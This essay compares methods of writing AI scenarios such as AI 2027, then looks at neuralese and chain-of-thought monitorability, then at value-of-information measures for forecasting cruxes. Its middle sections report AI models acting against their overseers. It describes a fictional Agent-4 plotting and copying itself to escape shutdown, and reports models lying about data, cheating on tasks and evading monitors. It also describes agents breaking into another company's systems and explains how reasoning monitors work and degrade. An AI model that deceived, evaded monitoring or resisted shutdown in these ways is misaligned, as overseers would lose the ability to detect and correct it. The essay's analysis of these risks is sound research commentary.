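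The MIRI essayist asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how his exercises had ended. Those statistics would be useful despite these biases. If the games kept ending the same way regardless of how the president's advisers leaned, that would be evidence that the vote isn't a branch point.

### Combining critical uncertainties

The other procedure starts from *critical uncertainties*, which are factors the writers judge to be both highly influential and highly uncertain. Governments and companies have long used it for planning because it produces several futures they can test a policy against. A recent example is *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British Government Office for Science published in June 2026. The team chose six critical uncertainties and gave each a scale from 1 to 5 for 2030.

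| Critical uncertainty | At 1 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems | Many compete, and open models are about as good as closed ones |
| Security | AI often escapes human control, and misuse is severe | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
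| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI runs through the whole economy with a great deal of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict and broken supply chains | Rivalry continues, but countries agree on shared standards |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of mid-2026. The team built five narratives from these scales. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In *Open Frontier*, progress slows just as much, but freely available models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, and criminals make full use of them. In both *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks and many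 new jobs appear in *Augmented Growth*, while in *Transformation Economy* AI displaces a large share of office workers and most of the profits go abroad. In *Take-Off*, AI surpasses experts at almost everything, and the leading systems have hidden goals of their own.

Comparing two narratives with the same capability level can reveal a branch point. *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* both score 1 for capability, but security scores 4 in *Slow Burn* and 2 in *Open Frontier*. The comparison can't show whether the spread of open models, the most obvious explanation, caused the difference, because adoption and cooperation also differ. To find out, the team would have to write a third narrative that changed only the availability of open models, and a planner with room for five narratives has little reason to use one on a near-duplicate.

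### Too many combinations

With two uncertainties and two answers each, there are four scenarios, which fit on a napkin. The number then grows very quickly. Ten factors with five possible values each give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

combinations. A team that spent one minute on each, day and night, would need more than 18 years.

Planners cut the number down with *morphological analysis*, which looks for pairs of values that can't occur together. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains why this is manageable. With *N* factors of *v* values each, the number of combinations is *v*ᴺ, but the number of pairs of values is only

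*N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *v*²

Ten factors with five values each give 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values, which a group can discuss in a few days. Each pair the group rules out eliminates every combination containing it, which in this example is 390,625 combinations.

Some pairs are contradictory by definition. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives an example from a Swedish study of bomb shelters, where one option was to build only in the largest cities and another was to give everyone shelter of the same quality. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as "earthquakes" and "stop them from happening" in a strategy for reducing disasters. Planners may also rule out a pair because they find it undesirable or impractical, but Ritchey warns them to do this carefully and to label such exclusions clearly.

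He reports that checking pairs typically eliminates 90% or even 99% of the combinations, but 1% of 9,765,625 is still about 97,700. Somebody then has to choose a handful of those, a choice that consistency rules can't determine. The first set of British scenarios, which the Government Office for Science developed in 2023, was small enough to show both stages clearly. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Checks for consistency and plausibility reduced these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

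Scenario writers can also use expert opinion to select scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes a project in which Kilian and colleagues considered 14 factors with 15,116,544 possible combinations. The team surveyed experts on each factor and used software to find four scenarios that matched clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that such scenarios can only be as good as the experts' forecasts, and that AI experts disagree widely.

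### What the pruning throws away

The choices are easiest to follow in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The team started with 25 factors. They set aside factors like a global recession, which mostly acted through other factors, and job losses, which were mostly a consequence. That left nine yes-or-no questions, with 512 possible sets of answers. The questions included whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether anyone knows a reliable way to align very capable systems.

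In its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations gives examples of what it struck out:

- An arms race between the United States and China without AI that can speed up AI research. The team considered this unrealistic.
- One developer at least a year ahead of everyone, together with an American lead over China of less than a year and no international agreement. The team thought these could not all be true.
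- No reliable alignment method and no automated AI research. In such a world AI would be weaker, so alignment would matter less.
- Powerful open models without large-scale misuse. The team thought this could well happen, but found the cases with misuse more relevant to policy.

These four exclusions alone reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Only the first two concern what could happen. The other two remove worlds for being less interesting to policymakers, but a government deciding whether to restrict open models would particularly want to see the world where they are harmless. Without it, the set can't show whether publishing the weights is enough to cause misuse.

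Even the exclusions on grounds of realism are debatable. In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalise its AI research when OpenBrain's systems speed up research by only 50%, far short of the Centre's threefold threshold. Governments can start racing because of what they expect AI to do later. Read literally, the second exclusion also removes any world in which a Chinese company leads by a year, because an American company that is behind is also less than a year ahead.

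The team sorted the survivors into about ten types and then wrote them up year by year. Where two scenarios began the same way, the team used the same text for both until a distinctive event separated them, which is how the forks arose. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents the published set to general readers. The set has five scenarios, *Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*, each with two endings.

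In *Plateau*, AI progress is stalling, and in early 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the result is disappointing, AI shares collapse, and society has time to adapt to modest, cheap and useful tools. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival soon releases a comparable model with open weights. Hackers remove its safeguards by December, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows.

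This fork depends on whether the training method works, whereas the one in *AI 2027* depends on a vote. The company decides to start the run in both endings, and the result depends on facts about training that nobody knows beforehand. Governments can't change that result by lobbying, but they could prepare for the method to succeed by strengthening their cyberdefences, which most of them fail to do in the story.

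The *Arms Race* fork came from expert reviewers of the draft. The team had assumed that an escalating race would end in open conflict. The reviewers suggested that the two powers might be more cautious and settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. The combinations had not produced this fork because none of the nine questions covered whether rivals would fight.

### The trouble with detail

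Both procedures face the main criticism of scenarios, which is that each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of being entirely right.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s that people often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error they called the *conjunction fallacy*. At a conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave estimates about three times as high, although the combined event can't be likelier than the break by itself.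 The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

Kahneman and Tversky's *simulation heuristic* is a related explanation. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine a course of events that leads to it, and a good scenario supplies that course of events.

The same habit may affect where writers place their forks. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people read about a man killed by a truck at a crossroads on his way home, then imagined how he might have survived. When the story said he had taken an unusual route, they tended to imagine him on his usual one. Hardly anyone imagined him arriving a few seconds earlier or later, which would also have saved him. People looking for the point where things could have gone differently seem drawn to exceptional events and overlook ordinary ones. A scenario writer with this habit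 could easily choose a tense committee vote as the fork and miss a dull decision, made two years earlier, about how to test models.

Experts make these errors too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. When they split those futures into more detailed scenarios and judged each one, their probabilities added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the flexible thinkers he called foxes, who were better forecasters in the rest of his research. They could see how almost any scenario might come about, so they gave each one too high a probability.

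### How the writers reply

Writers who combine uncertainties reply that they aren't forecasting. The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of its report, and the Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided against it. Leaving them out avoids publishing probabilities that add up to 150%. But a minister with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for *Take-Off* and how much on *Slow Burn*, and will rely on private estimates of the odds. If Tetlock is right, reading five persuasive narratives will inflate those estimates for all five.

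*AI 2027* does claim to be a forecast, so it needs a different defence. It argues that vague predictions are safe mainly because nobody can check them, and that specific ones let people see years later who was right. It also says that writing out the details made the team notice questions they would otherwise have missed. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the most likely option on the most important matters, such as whether AI would be misaligned, and accepted that many smaller details would be wrong. He gave the specific goals they chose for their AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Any real future will also include many things that looked unlikely beforehand.

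This is a good reply as far as it goes, and the arithmetic supports it. The figure of 11% is the chance that all ten details come true. Suppose the ending depends on only three of them, and the other seven could change without affecting it. The chance that those three hold is

0.8³ ≈ 51%

and the ending could also come about in other ways. So the number of details in a story tells a reader little about how likely its ending is. What matters is how many of them the ending needs, and a writer who wants readers to trust a forecast should say which ones those are. *AI 2027* does this in places. A note in the middle of the story says, for example, that it would be importantly different and more optimistic if AI systems still reasoned mostly in readable English. But it doesn't go through the plot and mark each event as essential or replaceable, and the disagreement over the stolen weights shows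 that readers can't be sure which is which.

### Is the slowdown a real option?

A fork needs two branches that could both happen. The MIRI essay praises *AI 2027* but argues that only the race ending is realistic, and that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". According to the essay, Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down, so it would have copied itself out of the data center or made other preparations well before the vote. The essay also argues that political leaders, who are used to managing people, would respond to a misaligned AI by demanding better oversight of the same system when they needed a fundamentally different one, and that if either country rolled back its best models, the other would overtake it.

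If the first objection is right, the vote comes too late to matter. Shutting down Agent-4 on OpenBrain's computers would achieve little if copies were already running elsewhere. The branch point would be earlier, before OpenBrain built Agent-4 or put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. The essay's author thinks that only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work and that getting one would be extremely hard.

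*AI 2027* answers the first objection by arguing that Agent-4 has no reason to risk escaping, because the company will keep giving it more responsibility and let it design its successor as long as it appears loyal. But that argument weakens once the safety team's memo is public and a shutdown is being discussed on the evening news. The two sides are closer on the politics than they sound, since *AI 2027* also considers the race more likely, and its slowdown was hard to write without relying on luck. They disagree about whether the good branch is merely unlikely or so unlikely that including it is misleading. Evidence from outside the story would help, such as how quickly real companies have withdrawn models after ambiguous warnings, and whether they did so when a competitor was close behind.

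### What each procedure tends to miss

A story written forward shows only one path. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors and doesn't show what would happen with a smaller one. The only way to find out is to write another story. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) does this, starting from a world in which two strong American rivals are each only one month behind. The *AI 2027* team wanted other people to write many such variants and offered prizes for the best, but Lifland told AXRP that the submissions were less exciting than the team had hoped. With few variants, most of the original's assumptions remain untested. The team has since written another scenario, *AI 2040*, which depicts what it thinks governments should do.

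Combining uncertainties in a grid covers more possible futures but loses the order of events. Ritchey notes that a consistency check tests only whether two conditions can exist together, not which one causes the other. A world with strong AI and a safety treaty looks the same on the grid whether the treaty came before or after the AI, though the order could determine whether the treaty helped. A grid can therefore show that two futures differ, but not when they split or whether anyone could have intervened.

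It also reflects the assumptions of the people who fill it in. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider use, and that laws, costs or public distrust could prevent this. None of the five narratives describes a world where AI is very capable but hardly anyone is allowed to use it, and where far fewer jobs are lost than the capability score would suggest. The narratives also deliberately leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against them. That makes sense for the purpose, but officials then have to add the branch points they have the most power over.

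## Does it matter whether AI systems reason in words people can read?

A less obvious turning point in *AI 2027* comes seven months before the committee's vote in October 2027, when OpenBrain lets its AI systems reason in long lists of numbers as well as in English. The story presents this as a technical breakthrough and mentions no argument about it. But in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander hopes that researchers who face the same choice in real life will remember it as "the decision that doomed humanity". OpenAI took a small step toward this kind of reasoning in 2026, so there is now some evidence from outside the story.

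### Two ways to think for longer

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes information up through a stack of layers, perhaps 100 of them in the biggest models. Within a pass, information flows only upwards, so a calculation with more steps than there are layers won't fit. The model can do a longer calculation by writing down an intermediate result, which it can read from the bottom layer on the next pass. The text it writes while working this way is its chain of thought.

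Instead of having the model write out its reasoning, a developer could feed its intermediate result straight back into the bottom layers. Near the top of the stack, that result is a *vector*, a list of several thousand numbers. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese" because the vectors are in the network's own language, which people can't read. In the story, the AI systems also use vectors to store memories and send messages to one another.

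The scenario gives an estimate of how much more information this could carry. If a model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, then choosing one of them conveys at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

which is about the size of a single number in the vector. Since the vector contains thousands of numbers, each step could carry over 1,000 times more information. A vector of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each, for example, holds 64,000 bits, or about 3,900 times as much as a token. These figures are upper limits, and a real model might use only a small part of the space.

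The scenario, published in 2025, reported no known case of a leading company doing this and suggested that the reason was the cost of training. A model that learns from ordinary text can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, because all the words are already there. With neuralese it has to go one token at a time, since each vector depends on the one before. The scenario projected that the trade-off would look much better by April 2027, as techniques improved and companies spent more of their training on the later stages, where predicting many words at once matters less.

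### What people learn from reading it

The best-known case for protecting readable reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations. They argue that a model has to write things down to complete a sufficiently hard task, so if the most serious harms need long planning, some of the plan must appear in the text, where a second AI system can read it and raise an alarm. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and some have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

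A model's written reasoning can be more candid than its final answer. Companies reward the answer during training and mostly don't grade the reasoning, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to look respectable.

*AI 2027* shows the difference this could make. The evidence against Agent-4 is all circumstantial, which makes it easy for OpenBrain's leaders to hesitate. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain builds a new model, Safer-1, that reasons in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can see it plotting and can see how each change to its training alters its goals. This lets them build an aligned successor, Safer-2, within about two months.

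In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), logs of the agents' chain of thought were decisive in explaining why they had acted as they did. The logs helped only after the break-in, however. Readable reasoning can prevent harm only if someone is reading it at the time and can stop the model.

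Alexander's description fits neuralese only if developers have a real choice about using it, the text they would give up is still informative, no other tool can replace that text, and the scenario's ending depends on whether they use neuralese. Any one of these conditions could fail even if the others hold.

### A choice or a drift?

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Astra, used a technique called recurrent depth. The model sends information through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. Alexander's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a simple example. If a model has four layers and runs the middle two three times, the information goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model does eight layers' worth of work before it writes anything.

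This is much less than the neuralese of *AI 2027*. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that the loop runs within a single token, and that the model carries no extra hidden state from one token to the next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A model could reach the same depth by adding ordinary layers, and nobody had objected when companies did that.

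Hashim (2026) reported in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had said the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Pachocki's statement, Greenblatt worried that OpenAI had set the number of loops low but might easily be able to increase it. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of this argument had co-written the 2025 position paper.

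Part of the dispute is about what counts as neuralese. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* prefers a rule about kind, under which a model uses neuralese if it feeds its reasoning back into itself in any form other than natural language. Pachocki's defence relies on a rule about amount, which limits how many steps a model takes between one piece of text and the next. A rule about amount is closer to what matters for safety but much easier to erode. A company can go from 200 layers to 250, then to 320, without ever having to announce that the model has stopped thinking in English.

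Even a small increase in a model's layers may matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes research suggesting that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without writing out its reasoning. If so, doubling the layers would let it do tasks about six times as long. The researchers aren't confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeating existing layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

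Text can also become unreadable while the architecture stays the same. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" while deciding to lie about scientific data. Korbak and colleagues list four ways in which companies could lose readable reasoning, and a new architecture is only one of them. A company might do more of the training that rewards correct answers, which does nothing to keep the model's English readable. It might train the reasoning itself to be short or inoffensive. Or it might train the answers to look good, and the habit might spread to the reasoning. Companies usually choose these methods to get a better or cheaper model, with the loss of readable reasoning as a side effect.

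So the single decision in *AI 2027* is the least realistic part of this story. *AI 2027* partly concedes this by saying that an artificial language, or English that models have learned to make look harmless, could play the same role in the plot.

### Does the text still reveal what drives the model?

In October 2025, leading AI models mostly reasoned in words people could read. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used an AI grader to score the reasoning of several leading models on *legibility* (whether a person can follow it) and *coverage* (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). The models scored high on both. The Google DeepMind team warned that the scores measure how models behave by default and are little evidence of how a model would behave if it were trying to hide something.

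Eleven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, described "a substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can judge Astra from its chain of thought. In one kind of test, OpenAI adds a hint to a problem and asks a second model, the monitor, whether the hint affected the answer. The monitor sees only the chain of thought. Its score is the rate at which it detects real effects multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports no effect. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by reporting an effect every time.

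Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When it wrote at length, most of the gap closed. On some health questions, though, material the testers had added changed Astra's answers, while the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that material. Those reasons were clear, but they would have misled a reader about why Astra answered as it did.

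OpenAI also measures *controllability*, how well a model can follow instructions about the style of its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning probably can't disguise it. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, though apparently only on tasks it could do without written reasoning.

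AI models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the time horizon of models without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year. The UK AI Security Institute then tested Astra on mathematics problems and measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is more than three doublings from one model to the next. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a jump that large is hard to explain by the ordinary trend.

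OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain why Astra controls its reasoning so much better. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the position paper and now at OpenAI, attributes the loss of monitorability to the models becoming more intelligent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that the decline is too large for greater intelligence alone to explain. Outsiders can't settle this without details of the architecture. If Korbak is right, banning neuralese to protect readable reasoning would leave the main cause of the decline in place.

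However, Astra still needs a chain of thought for hard problems, so it doesn't reason mainly outside text. No public model is known to use neuralese in the full sense. Other companies may follow OpenAI. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, which draws on The Information's report, mentions discussions of similar approaches at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Could something else read the vectors?

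If researchers could translate neuralese reliably, switching to it would matter much less. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander imagines that this could be done with interpreters built from models too simple to plot anything. Encouragingly, in a comment on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a researcher reports that his project could decode the intermediate states of Huginn, a small looped model. Looping may make decoding easier, because each pass has to leave the information in a form that the same layers can use again.

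But Huginn had no reason to hide anything. *AI 2027* describes the harder case, in which Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret networks like itself and keeps the method secret. People who suspect a model of lying can't rely on it to translate its own vectors. *What is neuralese?* compares the situation to hiring for a high-stakes job. A brain scan might one day reveal more than an interview, but no employer would stop interviewing before the scanner worked.

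OpenAI is looking into monitors that read a model's internal activity. These would be valuable however the argument about neuralese is resolved, because they would also cover the growing share of tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. Such monitors might eventually make up for a loss of readable text, but for now that possibility is a poor reason to accept the loss.

### Changing only this detail

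Comparing the two endings can't show how much neuralese matters, because a fair test would change one thing at a time and the endings differ in many ways. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 for caution, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, and several dozen outside researchers join the safety team, all before the company goes back to AIs that reason in English.

Suppose the committee votes to slow down but OpenBrain keeps using neuralese. The safety team has more people and more time, but it has to judge each new model by its behaviour, and Agent-4 also behaved well. The team might still catch a misaligned model, since in the story it catches Agent-4 by questioning isolated copies, which contradict one another. Its chances of building an aligned successor in two months look poor, because the team did that there by reading Safer-1's reasoning.

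Now suppose that OpenBrain doesn't adopt neuralese in March, or at any later point, and everything else stays the same. If Agent-4 plots against the company, it has to do at least some of the plotting in English. The leaked memo would then quote the plot, and the October vote to carry on would be much harder to defend. AI 2027 gives much the same reason for optimism about readable English, which is that misalignment would be far easier to notice.

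But requiring AIs to reason in English would also affect how fast they do research. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, while Agent-4 managed 70, and the scenario attributes the difference to the changes that made Safer-1 safer. In a month, Safer-1 makes about 20 months of ordinary progress, and Agent-4 makes nearly six years. If English slows research by anything like that much, a company that requires it when its rivals don't will soon lose its lead, and the world will get neuralese anyway. Only a rule that covers all the leading companies would prevent this.

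Keeping reasoning readable may in reality sacrifice far less capability. Alexander asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to estimate the benefit of doubling a model's depth by looping. It estimated a gain of 0.03 of a model generation, compared with 0.25 for doubling the number of real layers. That is only an AI system's guess, but it fits the published research. Huginn used an average of 32 loops, while two later looped models used four and two. If heavy looping brings so little, companies could agree to avoid it without giving up much. A comment on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes the opposite case, in which neuralese makes models meaningfully better and every company adopts it.

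### How strong a branch point is it?

People who consider this detail decisive tend to assume that models will keep needing text for anything difficult, so a decision to remove it would take away a way of monitoring models that people could have kept. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, fears that if OpenAI takes looping further, it will be able to increase the recurrence massively and destroy the ability to monitor. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, considers looping secondary because a larger model would also do more of its thinking out of sight. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. Others expect monitoring to become less effective even if nobody decides to remove the text. Mowshowitz thinks that if greater capability alone explains the decline in monitorability, this kind of monitoring is unlikely to last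 another year without active work to improve it. Pachocki also calls it fragile and says it is getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

The evidence from 2026 favours those who expect readable reasoning to fade, though it comes mostly from one company's models. In *AI 2027*, neuralese is a strong branch point because it determines how much people know when they make the story's central choice. Outside the story it is a moderate one, because readability is being lost gradually and a decision about neuralese controls only part of that loss. The loss would still matter a great deal to anyone who thinks misalignment is likely and hard to detect. It matters least if alignment turns out to be easy, or if leaders would ignore an AI's confession even in plain English.

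The observation most likely to change this judgement is how long a task the next few leading models can do without writing anything. If that stays near half an hour while the tasks they can do with written reasoning keep getting longer, models will still have to write out long plans, and a company that abandoned written reasoning would be making the choice Alexander describes. If it grows to several days in models without any new kind of recurrence, that choice will hardly matter. Outsiders would also need to know how much hidden reasoning the architecture allows. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure this, which would let companies publish the figure. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is.

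## How can the importance of a crux be measured?

"Moderate" only vaguely describes how much the decision about neuralese matters. A forecaster can often replace such a word with a number if she can say how likely each answer to a question is and what she would believe after hearing it. The usual measure is *value of information* (VOI), how much she expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty about the ultimate question.

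### Uncertainty in bits

One way to measure uncertainty starts from surprise. If a forecaster gave something a probability of *x* and it happens, her surprise in *bits* is

surprise = −log₂ *x*

An outcome that a forecaster was certain of carries zero bits of surprise, a fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. *Information scoring* describes a guessing game in which a hint raises the probability a player gives to the true winner from 25% to 50%. The winner's name would have carried two bits of surprise before the hint and one bit after it, so the hint was worth one bit.

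Now take a forecaster who thinks an AI catastrophe by 2100 has a 10% chance. A catastrophe would surprise her by 3.32 bits, and the absence of one by 0.152 bits. Weighted by how likely she thinks each is, her average surprise will be

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.469 bits

This average is the *entropy* of her forecast. For any probability *x*, it is

*H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

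Entropy is zero at 0% and 100%, where she has no doubt, and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%.

The VOI of a crux is her entropy now minus the entropy she expects to have once she knows the answer:

VOI = *H*(*p*) − *qH*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)*H*(*p*₀)

- *p* is her current probability for the ultimate question.
- *q* is the probability that the answer to the crux is yes.
- *p*₁ is what her forecast would be after a yes.
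- *p*₀ is what it would be after a no.

### A likely crux and a dramatic one

Suppose a forecaster is considering two cruxes (the figures are invented). Crux A is whether independent testers will find by 2030 that a leading AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She gives this a 20% chance. A yes would raise her forecast of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, and a no would lower it to 5%.

VOI of A = 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286 ≈ 0.064 bits

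Crux B is whether an AI system will seize control of a country's army by 2030. She gives this a 1% chance. A yes would raise her forecast to 90%, and a no would lower it to about 9.2%.

VOI of B = 0.469 − 0.01 × 0.469 − 0.99 × 0.443 ≈ 0.026 bits

Learning that an AI coup will happen would change her mind far more than a test result would. But she is 99% sure that there will be no coup, and having that confirmed would hardly change her mind. Before she knows either answer, the question about the test is therefore worth about two and a half times as much to her.

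### Answers that don't add up

As a formula, the rule that a forecaster's two conditional forecasts must average back to her current one is

*p* = *qp*₁ + (1 − *q*)*p*₀

So if a forecaster gives three of the numbers, anyone can work out the fourth:

*p*₀ = (*p* − *qp*₁) / (1 − *q*)

For the coup, this is (0.10 − 0.01 × 0.90) / 0.99, which is where the 9.2% came from.

McCaslin and colleagues asked for only three numbers in their survey and used this relation to catch impossible answers. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, gives a crux a 40% chance, and says a yes would raise the risk to 30%. The yes cases alone contribute 0.4 × 30% = 12%, which is already more than 10%, so the forecast after a no would have to be about −3%. The survey prompted respondents to revise such answers.

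*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the study of worried and sceptical forecasters, describes a similar check. Of 647 sets of answers, the researchers dropped six that were still impossible after they had asked for revisions. They dropped another seven that they took to be mistakes, because those answers implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the answer to the crux question was no.

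Checking three numbers for consistency catches only gross errors. Suppose someone gives crux A a 20% chance and thinks a yes would raise her forecast from 10% to 30%, while a no would leave it at 10%. These beliefs average to 14%, which contradicts her current forecast of 10%. The survey would hide the inconsistency by calculating the last number from the other three, which gives 5%. Asking for all four numbers would reveal it.

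*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* is more tolerant of inconsistent forecasts. In its example, an expert starts at 10%, then gives answers about a related event that imply 13%. The post reasonably argues that 13% may well be the better forecast, because the expert learned something by thinking about the event. But it also puts the inconsistent numbers straight into its formula for VOI, on the grounds that a question that changed someone's mind must be informative. This confuses the value of thinking about a question with the value of its answer. If the expert ends up at 13% whether the answer is yes or no, the answer has no value, yet the formula still gives it about 0.007 bits. It would be better to change the starting forecast to 13% before calculating VOI.

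### Percentage of the maximum

Bits are awkward for comparing people who start from very different forecasts. Learning the answer to the ultimate question would remove all of a forecaster's uncertainty, so the maximum VOI is *H*(*p*). This is 0.469 bits for a forecaster at 10%, but about 0.013 bits for one at 0.12%, the sceptics' median in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. Even the answer to the ultimate question would therefore give that sceptic fewer bits than our forecaster gets from the question about the coup.

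The Forecasting Research Institute therefore divides VOI by this maximum:

percentage of maximum VOI = VOI / *H*(*p*)

Crux A scores 13.6%, which means the forecaster expects the test result to remove that share of her uncertainty about catastrophe. Crux B scores 5.5%.

Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of a fairly good score. The worried forecaster from the first section is at 25% and would move to 6.2% or 29.7%. A sceptic at 1%, who also gives the crux a 20% chance, would move to 3.37% after a yes or 0.41% after a no. The worried forecaster's crux scores over five times higher in bits (0.042 against 0.0075), but lower as a share of the maximum (about 5% against about 9%).

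Raw scores and percentages of the maximum score give the same ranking when one person ranks cruxes for one ultimate question, because every score has the same maximum. Percentages are fairer for comparing people, but they can make a crux look important even when someone has almost no doubt about the ultimate question.

### Three measures, three rankings

There are other ways to measure a crux's importance besides VOI. Dai and colleagues list several families of measures and note that they can rank the same questions differently. For example, the forecaster could add a third crux, Crux C, which is whether worldwide spending on AI chips will double by 2030. She gives it a 50% chance, and the answer would move her forecast to 15% or 5%.

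| | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes / no | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Expected absolute change | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: avoiding shutdown** | 20% | 30% / 5% | 3.9 | 8 points | 0.064 bits |
| **B: AI coup** | 1% | 90% / 9.2% | 81 | 1.6 points | 0.026 bits |
| **C: chip spending** | 50% | 15% / 5% | 1.6 | 5 points | 0.021 bits |

The coup ranks first by *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely a yes is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A yes multiplies the odds of catastrophe by this ratio. A coup would raise those odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. The ratio is the right number to use once a coup has happened, but it is a poor guide to which question to ask because it leaves out how likely a yes is. If the forecaster gave a coup a one-in-a-million chance but would still raise the forecast to 90% if it happened, the ratio would still be 81.

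*Expected absolute change* is the average number of percentage points the forecast would move, up or down. For crux A it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. It is the easiest measure to explain, and it ranks the coup last. It differs from VOI because it counts one move of 80 points the same as 80 moves of one point, whereas VOI gives big moves extra weight. VOI also gives extra weight to moves near 0% or 100%. A rise from 0.1% to 1.1% counts for about 80 times as many bits as a rise from 50% to 51%.

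The better measure depends on the purpose. VOI suits a forecaster who thinks an elevenfold rise in a small risk is much more informative than a slight change in a probability near 50%. But someone estimating expected deaths may care about percentage points, since each extra point of risk adds the same number of expected deaths whatever the initial risk.

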